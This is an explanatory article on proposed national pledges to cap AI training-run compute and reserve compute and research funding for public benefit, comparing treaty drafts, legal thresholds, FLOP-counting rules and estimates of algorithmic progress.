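# National pledges to limit AI training runs and reserve compute and funding for public benefit

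## What would a country promise, and why both things at once?

In a national pledge on AI training and public benefit, a country would promise that nobody on its territory will train an AI model using more than a set amount of computing power. It would also promise to set aside a share of its AI computing power and research money for uses that it can show to be good for society. No country has made this pledge, but researchers and campaigners have proposed versions of each part, usually separately.

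A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust repeatedly while processing text, images and other data. A training run is the computation that makes these adjustments. Using the trained model, for example to answer questions or write code, is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, the processing power of specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres.

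Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). Larger runs may well have taken place since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports little data on closed models after early 2025.

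The size of a training run matters because a model trained with more compute tends to be more capable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months for 13 years, a 350-million-fold increase. Developers paid for this growth because models improved smoothly with more compute, data and parameters. The frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day and the work that produces them, has therefore belonged to organisations with very large numbers of chips. The link between compute and ability is loose, since a specialised model can do impressive things with little compute and better methods get more out of each chip.

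Governments can also count compute more easily than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and talented engineers are hard to count, even setting aside concerns about civil liberties. Chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues point out that a large AI data centre can cover several football fields and needs heavy power and cooling, so it is hard to hide. A chip's owner can stop other people from using it. Chips have measurable speeds, so an inspector can add them up, and a handful of firms control the key steps in making the advanced ones. Outsiders already do some of this measuring. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Finding a data centre is easier than learning what its chips are computing, which takes the owner's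 cooperation or some other form of access.

### A sample pledge

The text below is invented, and so are its numbers. It shows how short the two promises could be.

> 1. *Training limit.* No person, company or public body will carry out a training run larger than 10^26 FLOP in the Republic.
>
> 2. *Reserved compute.* Each calendar year, at least 15% of the chip-hours that AI data centres in the Republic deliver will go to beneficial purposes.
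>
> 3. *Reserved research money.* At least 10% of public and private spending on AI research in the Republic will go to beneficial purposes.
>
> 4. *Purposes.* Before the pledge takes effect, the government will file a list of beneficial purposes and, for each one, a test that outsiders can use to judge whether a project serves it. The opening list is AI safety research, defence against cyberattacks and epidemics, public health, clean energy, and education.
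>
> 5. *Yearly report.* By 31 March the government will publish the capacity of every large AI data centre, the size of the ten largest training runs, and the chip-hours and money that went to each purpose.

Clause 1, the training limit, is set at 10^26 FLOP and would rule out any run more than a fifth the size of Grok 4's. Clauses 2 and 3 make up the reserved share. Because chips differ in speed, chip-hours are usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same total performance. If the Republic had a million H100-equivalents running all year, clause 2 would set aside about 1.3 billion chip-hours, or 150,000 of them running full-time.

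Clause 5 borrows from *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, in which Behrens, Janků and colleagues (2024) proposed a Global Compute Registry to the G7 countries. Owners of large clusters would report location, capacity and changes of ownership, along with who uses the chips and for what type of work. The registry would publish a yearly account of the world's compute. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, wanted membership open to all countries because the scheme would achieve little without China.

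The training limit exists only in proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) includes one in a draft treaty, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one for a coalition led by the United States and China. Governments have used similar compute thresholds for lighter requirements. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required American companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

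Some existing schemes partly resemble the reserved share. The United States, Britain and the European Union all fund public AI computing for researchers, providing machines or time on them. But none of these schemes reserves a fixed fraction of all the AI compute in a country, including compute in private data centres. Such a reservation is still only a proposal, as is the registry.

The proposal that comes closest to combining both promises is *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios of AI development. Under its main example, each leading American company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, meant to make models less likely to cause harm. That leaves 5% for capability research, which makes models more powerful or cheaper to train. These rules control how a company divides its compute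 but don't cap the size of a single training run. "Beneficial compute" in a broad sense appears only in a list of other things a regulator might target. The group's *AI 2040* presents a larger plan, in which Washington and Beijing agree to hold back, as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Why a limit needs somewhere for the compute to go

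A ceiling on single training runs does not limit total compute. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year about evenly between research and inference. Half of those chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in roughly three and a half days, and could complete more than a hundred such runs in a year.

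So a developer under the sample limit would still have its chips and would look for other ways to use them, and experiments are an obvious one. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Developers use experiments to raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, and each gain lets a run below the limit produce a stronger model. A training limit on its own could therefore push compute into research that makes the limit less effective.

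The AI Futures Project starts from the same problem. Many ways of slowing AI development take compute away from it, and somebody must decide how to use that compute instead. The group sees two main uses, serving paying customers and safety research. It also worries that under a long international agreement, chips that do no capability research will pile up, and that their owners could turn them all back to it at once if the agreement collapses. It calls this danger dry tinder. A reserved share does not remove the danger, because chips used to model epidemics can quickly be switched to training a frontier model. A 15% share also would not use most of the compute that the limit frees. Giving freed compute a use is therefore a modest reason to combine the two promises at the sample pledge's level, and a stronger one if the share is larger.

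### Why a reserved share needs a limit

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025. If a country adopted only clauses 2 to 5, a company growing at that rate would be back to its old total about six weeks after giving up 15% of its chips.

The effect on the pace of research would also be small. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economist's model of how an AI company should divide its chips, writes the speed of capability progress as

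speed = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the company's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research when models have reached capability F. The exponent ε sets how strongly speed responds to compute. Gan's scenario sets it at one half, so halving the research share cuts the speed to about 71% of its original level, and a 15% cut in research compute leaves it at 92%. The value of ε is an assumption, but with any value below one, speed falls proportionally less than compute. A reserved share can support useful work, but it barely slows progress at the frontier.

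### What each promise does for the other

Delay is worth more if someone uses the time to develop protections. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), another economic model, treats a risky technology as being in a bad state that can turn good as protective measures arrive. The rate at which this happens does not rise as the technology spreads, and may fall, because harms at large scale are harder to fix. Going slowly therefore gives more time to put protections in place while the harms are still manageable. The model does not specify who does the protective work, and setting aside compute and money for it is one way to get it done.

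Gan's model gives another reason to join the two promises. It divides the danger into a risk that builds up every month a capable model is in use and a risk that comes with each step up in capability. In the model, slowing down leaves the step risk unchanged and adds months of exposure to the monthly risk. It helps only through the safety knowledge gained in the meantime, which lowers every later risk, so a slowdown in which nobody learned anything would make matters worse. But if most safety progress comes from people thinking and needs few chips, the delay provides most of the benefit and extra safety compute adds little. Nobody knows how much safety progress depends on compute.

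There is also a political reason to make both promises. A training limit has visible losers, including the companies that hoped to build the next model, and its main benefit is a disaster that does not happen. Sastry and colleagues expect a related measure, a quota on chip production, to raise prices for buyers who already struggle to afford compute and to provoke lasting opposition from chipmakers. Hospitals and universities with reserved chip-hours would be a constituency in favor of the pledge. The 2025 agreement draft takes a similar approach, since it would stop dangerous advances while keeping the AI applications that people already use. It is a reasonable guess that visible benefits would make voters or legislators accept a limit, but no government has tried it.

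### Differential technological development

The theory behind pairing limits with subsidies is older than the present AI industry. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development. He wrote that societies should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints the passage and discusses it line by line. Bostrom's concern was the order in which technologies arrive. Vaccines, diagnostics and protective gear should come before new biological weapons, because a dangerous technology is very hard to take back once many people have it.

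According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress* entry, Bostrom proposed the idea as an alternative to slowing down technology in general. He doubted that a ban on anything profitable could be watertight, at least for technologies that do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Frontier training depends on chips from a few very large plants, so it is a better candidate for a limit than most of the technologies he had in mind.

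Later, in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues set out to establish when and how governments could put the idea into effect. Sastry and colleagues applied it to compute, and their argument bears directly on the joined pledge. They argue that because the cost of reaching any given level of AI capability falls over time, hardware too common to regulate will eventually be able to do what only giant data centres can do now, and some of that will be dangerous. A training limit can only delay this a little, but in the meantime the big, countable data centres can work on defences such as better cybersecurity and biosecurity. Gan describes moving compute between safety and capability research as a quantitative form of the same principle.

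The principle does not justify every possible use of a reserved share. An AI tutor for schools may be an excellent use of chips without protecting anybody from dangerous technology. Education is on the sample list because it is useful and popular, and it needs a different justification from biosecurity.

Nielsen doubts that anyone can reliably sort technologies, even within the protective group. A missile shield looks defensive, but it also lets a country strike first with less fear of retaliation. In 2002, Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early because it could help against other risks, but few people who use his principle today would include it. Nielsen advises continually re-examining the labels and getting independent opinions on them. A pledge that followed this advice would list its purposes and give somebody the power to revise the list.

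### The case for keeping them apart

Combining the two promises gives negotiators more to settle. A training limit requires a number, a definition of a run and a way to check compliance. For a reserved share, they must also decide whose compute counts, what qualifies as research spending, which purposes are eligible and who judges doubtful projects. The AI Futures Project favours safety floors and would include one in a simple pause if possible, but it acknowledges that this would complicate the pause because safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart. In its modelling, the project assumes that research under a 25% safety floor would yield as much capability progress as another 5% of compute, doubling the 5% that companies were supposed to have left for capability research.

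A vague promise can also weaken a precise one. Miotti's draft treaty contains both kinds. It bans systems above 10^24 FLOP, a figure an inspector could check against records, while its article on sharing the benefits of AI commits states to collaborate in good faith on effective measures. A government could do almost nothing and claim to have honoured that commitment. If both promises are in one document, a country that no longer wants the limit can use a dispute over whether some project was truly beneficial as a respectable excuse to leave.

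The strongest objection is that governments will keep the popular half, public compute, and drop the limits on training. They are already doing so, in the sense that public compute programmes exist and training limits do not. Even those programmes often fall short of wider public benefit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that most of them mainly serve researchers, and warned that badly designed ones could entrench the dominance of the largest AI companies. An early European attempt to pair the two ideas also put more weight on compute than on limits. *Advanced AI technical state of play*, Juijn's report for the International Center for Future Generations, urged the EU to use its public supercomputers for work on the understanding, safety and control of advanced AI. For large training runs, it recommended only that governments monitor those above 10^26 FLOP and share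 what they learned.

A drafter could try to stop governments from dropping the training limit and keeping the other promises by making the promises legally dependent on each other. A government that exceeded the limit could then no longer claim credit for its hospitals and laboratories, but a missed target for education spending would also put the limit at risk. Keeping the promises separate would protect the limit from disputes over spending but leave governments free to abandon it. For anyone mainly concerned with frontier AI, the safer choice is probably to make the limit legally independent and treat the reserved share as a companion pledge, though this gives up much of the political leverage that was a reason for joining the two.

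## How would a limit on training runs be written?

The sample pledge forbids any training run larger than 10^26 FLOP. Before an inspector could apply this limit, the pledge would have to define how to count the operations in a run and where a run begins and ends. Engineers largely agree on how to count operations, but the boundaries of a run are harder to define because developers build a modern model in several stages, often with help from other models. Developers could use any stage the definition leaves out to get around the limit.

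### Counting the operations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the chips run a forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. This gives a rule of thumb:

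training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating text uses only the forward pass, so it takes a third as much compute per token, the ratio used in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026).

The rule works for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the count should include only the active parameters, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). A limit on parameters alone would miss small models trained on very large amounts of data. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act (2025) give the example of a model with only 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train because its developer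 used 36 trillion tokens.

The Commission also accepts a count based on hardware:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a thousand H100s take about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 chips the same 29 days, or 10,000 chips most of a year. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can calculate the run's maximum size without seeing the model.

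Miotti's draft treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training in faster 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a literal reading would leave most of a modern run uncounted. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, and President Biden's executive order also covered integer operations. The Commission lets developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. That margin is acceptable for a reporting rule, but under a ban, a developer who reported 0.9 × 10^26 operations could be well over the limit. The pledge would therefore need either a tighter margin or a rule that the top of the estimated range must stay below the limit.

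### Where a run begins and ends

Most of the compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the higher-scoring answers.

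Much of the computation in reinforcement learning changes no parameters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts ten operations per parameter per token: two for the forward pass that generates the answers, two for the forward pass that checks them against a reference copy of the model, and the usual six for the update. A rule that counted only updates would miss four of the ten. Scoring the answers can add more computation. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, follows the Commission's hardware formula and includes the 32 chips that ran a judging model throughout each reinforcement-learning stage.

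The European Commission counts the compute used to generate training data, including data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission exempts generated data that is publicly accessible, so a developer could avoid the count by publishing its data the day before training on it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests still counting the compute for data that the same developer released within, say, the previous six months.

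For most models these choices would change the total only modestly. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model had another model of the same size write 5 trillion tokens of training data, and then used 1 trillion tokens of answers in reinforcement learning. Each stage would add 7 × 10^23 FLOP on the full count, bringing the total to 7.7 × 10^24. Counting parameter updates alone would give 6.7 × 10^24, about 13% less. The gap will widen if reinforcement learning keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff in 2025, reports that compute for this kind of reasoning training was rising about tenfold every three to five months. Reasoning training also improved ability more per operation than pretraining did. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a hard science test where GPT-4o scored 48%, after extra training that probably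 used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, though o1 also ran for longer on each answer.

Fine-tuning somebody else's model is harder to fit into one total. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found a small but statistically significant gain in performance at about that level. The Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, proposes a flat limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training older models in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. For the 70-billion-parameter example, the three thresholds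 would be about 9 × 10^23, 2 × 10^24 and 10^23 FLOP, respectively. An advantage of the flat limit is that the allowance doesn't grow with the power of the model being modified.

Distillation makes a far bigger difference. It trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student can end up much more capable than its own training compute would suggest. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the student kept 97% of the teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues would count it, and they cite DeepSeek-V3 as a warning. Its developer reported direct costs below $6 million, which left out the cost of the stronger model that, by their account, it had learned from.

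Neither ignoring the teacher model's compute nor counting it in full suits a ban very well. If the teacher doesn't count, a developer can use a model from before the pledge, far above the limit, to train a series of strong students below the limit. If the teacher counts in full, a company with a legal model of 9 × 10^25 FLOP could not make a cheaper version of it with another 2 × 10^25, because the total would pass the limit of 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a rule in between. They estimate that distillation and related methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and they would have regulators adjust for that saving. A student model would then count for up to ten times its own training compute.

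Finally, a developer could stop a run just short of the limit, save the parameters and start a "new" run from them, or it could train several models and merge them. The Commission addresses both by also counting the compute used to produce any parameters that a developer starts from or merges. A developer could also divide the work among companies, so Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as one developer.

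They would also count discarded attempts, which the Commission mostly leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from a body set up by large AI companies, also takes the narrower view, and Casper and colleagues criticise it for opening loopholes. For a limit on single runs, I would use the narrower count in most cases, because a broader one would turn the pledge into a limit on a company's whole research budget. But a developer who trains twenty candidates just below the limit and keeps the best one has still benefited from the other nineteen.

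An added definition for the sample pledge, also invented, could settle most of this:

> *Size of a training run.* The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations, at any precision, used to produce the model. It includes (a) pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including the generation and scoring of answers; (b) the generation of training data, kept or discarded, unless the public had free access to the data six months before the run began; and (c) the full size of any earlier run whose parameters the developer started from or merged in. If the model learned by imitating a larger one, the run's total counts tenfold. Developers who work together on a model count as one developer. The developer will file an estimate before starting the run and will stop if the running count reaches the limit.

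Point (c) would forbid even light fine-tuning of existing models that exceed the limit, so the pledge would also need an allowance for this, like MIRI's 10^23. The definition also doesn't cover inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute. They want regulators to take inference into account, but a ceiling on training can't easily do so, because the developer may not decide until years after training how much compute to use when running the model.

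### The Miotti treaty

Miotti proposed two compute thresholds in 2023. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the Moratorium Threshold. Developers of systems between 10^21 FLOP, the Danger Threshold, and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. The states would review the thresholds at least once a year, and Miotti expects the thresholds to fall as methods improve. An international agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

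Miotti defends compute as a proxy for capability, while conceding that it is imperfect, but gives no derivation for either number. The lower threshold is so low that the treaty would regulate university groups and some hobbyists, since a single H100 reaches 10^21 FLOP in 29 days. The ban on possession is a bigger problem because signatories would have to outlaw files that are already on private computers worldwide. By MIRI's count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the developers of many had released the parameters publicly.

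### The MIRI agreement

MIRI's draft keeps the ban at 10^24 FLOP but lets people keep using older models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval. The country concerned would hand over the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, give officials supervised access to the data, and wait for written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities. It could also permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. An earlier version, published with the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, was more lenient on approval, letting a run go ahead if officials did not respond within 30 days, unless they had given notice that they needed longer.

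The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has explained its numbers more fully than anyone else. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* mainly argues that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself, and that nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It therefore set a line a little below good 2025 models that it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Setting the line below those models also allows for better methods in the year or two before any agreement could take effect. The lower line, 10^22 FLOP, is meant to be high enough that hobbyists won't cross it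 by accident.

The argument supports a low limit but gives no specific reason to choose 10^24 FLOP over 10^23 or 10^25. MIRI calls the numbers its best guess and describes the choice as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. It also accepts that setting the limit too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example above would exceed the limit sixfold, and it is small compared with Grok 4.

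A low limit is also harder to police. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, which many companies could afford. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that hidden facilities become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and 1,000 would be enough to exceed 10^24 FLOP in a month. MIRI proposes monitoring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, though it doubts that anyone could reliably find clusters that small. It calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming full rated speed at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about five years.

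### The conditional treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would allow training above the threshold but require audits. Government AI safety institutes would test the model at intervals during its development, and other auditors could examine the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused.

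The proposal does not specify a threshold. It would have the institutes set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it, because it treats the right level as an open research question. It considers compute good for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly recommends using compute to decide which models to examine, and using the examination to inform what to do about them. This avoids MIRI's problem of justifying a ban on models that may be harmless.

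The treaty would then depend on the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the results can change with the wording of a prompt, that nobody can foresee every dangerous ability, and that Britain's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A model that answers biology questions well may still be no help to someone trying to make a weapon, so governments could argue over what a worrying score means when they need to decide how to act. Auditors would be examining a model that already exists, at least in part, and MIRI wants to limit compute because this may be too late. China also has no official national safety institute, although several Chinese bodies do similar work.

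A country that adopted this design would promise to examine large training runs closely and to stop some of them. This is a weaker pledge than promising that no run on its territory will exceed a set size, but more governments could probably sign it.

### A thousandfold disagreement

Other drafts set the limit much higher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) chooses compute because regulators can measure it objectively and act on it early. A comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten lists that paper's ban at 10^25 FLOP. In the same comparison, *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and others, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both ban runs only above 10^27 FLOP and require licences from 10^25. Miotti's proposed threshold for a ban therefore rose a thousandfold in two years, from a level that dozens of models had passed to one that would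 permit a run twice the size of Grok 4's.

| Text | Ban above (FLOP) | Lighter rules from (FLOP) | H100s that reach the ban in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | 1,000 |
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1,000 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | none listed | 10,000 |
| Sample pledge | 10^26 | none | 100,000 |
| *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 1,000,000 |
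| Scholefield and colleagues | none | left to safety institutes | – |

The two plans with the highest ban thresholds also limit the speed of computing facilities, to 10^19 operations a second in *A Narrow Path* and 10^20 in Aguirre's. The lower limit is the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a facility of that size would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which gives inspectors plenty of time to notice. The sample pledge has no speed limit. It could add one, but that would also restrict data centres that only serve customers.

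### Thresholds already in law

The best-known legal threshold, the EU's 10^25 FLOP, does not ban larger training runs but places extra duties on their developers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. If the developer convinces the Commission that the model is less capable than presumed, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold as subject to these duties. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps identify which models count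 as general-purpose.

American attempts have settled on a threshold of 10^26 operations. Biden's reporting rule, since revoked, used it, as did SB 1047, a bill passed by California's legislature that covered models that exceeded the threshold and cost over $100 million to train. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, questioning whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

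These laws give a pledge definitions to use and some experience in applying them. But a training limit would need more careful counting, because mistakes under these laws are easier to correct. If the EU's method puts a harmless model over the threshold, its developer has to file a notice and perhaps contest the classification. If it misses a distilled model, the Commission can designate that model later. A ban has to be right before training starts, and a mistake either blocks a useful model or allows one that nobody can recall. The exemption for teacher models is tolerable in the AI Act but would be a serious loophole in a training limit.

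### Fixed and relative limits

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as developers use more compute for training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed two such thresholds. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would train models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165), and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81).

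Those are 90% intervals. The forecast is based on a database of notable models, so its medians are probably too low, and it assumes that nobody imposes a limit. A regulator handling notifications can use it to plan for its workload, and a country considering a ban can use it to estimate roughly how many models the ban would affect. If the whole world adopted the sample pledge, developers would have to shrink or abandon around 80 models that they would otherwise have released by 2028.

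Kumar and Manning also looked at a relative threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. This would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, so a regulator could plan around it. It suits the EU's purpose because the Act targets the most advanced models of the day.

If a ban used a relative threshold, its limit would depend on what developers outside the pledge did. Suppose countries forbade runs larger than a tenth of the largest so far. With Grok 4 as the largest, the limit would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If everybody complied, the record would never change, so the limit would stay fixed. If a company in a country outside the pledge then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the limit for everyone inside would jump to 5 × 10^26. Some governments might like that, because it would stop them falling ever further behind a country that refused to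 join, but it would also let one defector loosen the rules for all the others. Enforcing the limit would also require knowing the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

An early version of SB 1047 used a third approach, covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, however little compute it used. This would have kept up as algorithms became more efficient, but it required developers to predict a model's abilities before training it, and the final bill dropped the idea.

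Most drafters therefore choose a fixed number and give somebody the power to change it, but they differ on how quickly it could change. Miotti would leave changes to the yearly conference, Casper and colleagues suggest quarterly or half-yearly updates, and Heim and Koessler would consider revisions every couple of months. Under MIRI's agreement, the head of the technical body could change the limit at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. For a national pledge, it is probably safest to let a technical agency lower the limit on its own but require a vote of the legislature to raise it, since companies will nearly always push for a higher limit.

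## How long would the limit hold AI capabilities back?

A training limit caps the number of operations in a run, but developers keep getting more out of each operation. They can therefore train stronger models every year without exceeding it. How quickly the limit weakens depends mainly on how fast methods and data improve, and estimates of that speed vary greatly.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two influences in a quantity called effective compute:

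effective compute = raw compute × algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency triples every year, then five years after the limit takes effect it will be 3^5, or 243, times higher. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then do what took about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, which is roughly half the size of Grok 4's run.

The tripling comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others on language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pretraining, and most later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 standard tests, and fitted the equation

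C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability and F is the FLOP used to train it. The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. When b rises by Δb, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 a year. The weak point is k, which comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Taken separately, the families give yearly factors of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

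The same equation can be used to estimate how fast AI would improve if training runs stopped growing. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods and data alone would have produced roughly 0.3 of that. So a limit that froze the size of the largest runs would slow progress to a little over half its recent pace. Two years at that reduced pace would bring about as much improvement as there was from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

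Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Unlike the 2024 paper's figure, this one is meant to include post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range of 2× to 6×, but that range comes from a 2024 study. The 10× figure is a better starting point than 3×, though its author says it might change from one day to the next.

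Small developers catching up can progress even faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model's performance fell by 16× or 60× a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages across levels of ability. A critic commenting on the longer version objected that the detailed results ranged from about 1.2× to more than 19,000×, which the critic saw as a sign of an unreliable method. But the critic also expected a more than tenfold fall over the next year at one level of ability. MIRI's own overall expectation is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

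The catch-up rate matters most if the limit, like MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, is far below the compute used to train the best existing models. Developers working under the limit can copy techniques and training data from those models until their own are as capable. After that, they have no stronger models to copy from, and progress should slow.

### The falling price of AI

The price of using AI is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price per token for a given level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. This figure measures what users pay to run a model, not how efficiently models are trained. Cheaper chips, competition between sellers, smaller models and better ways of running them can all lower the price, so it can fall even if training a model takes as many FLOP as before.

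The paper tried to separate these causes by looking only at open models, where competition keeps profit margins thin, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left about 3× a year for better algorithms, according to the passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The rate at which prices fall also varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5× a year on one mathematics test and 3.23× on another. The training figures are more relevant for estimating how fast a training limit weakens, though falling prices matter for inference.

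### Would the limit slow research too?

Most estimates of efficiency gains come from years when training runs were growing, and the growth itself may have caused some of the gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At that scale, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The 2024 paper had estimated a total gain of 22,000× from 2012 to 2023.

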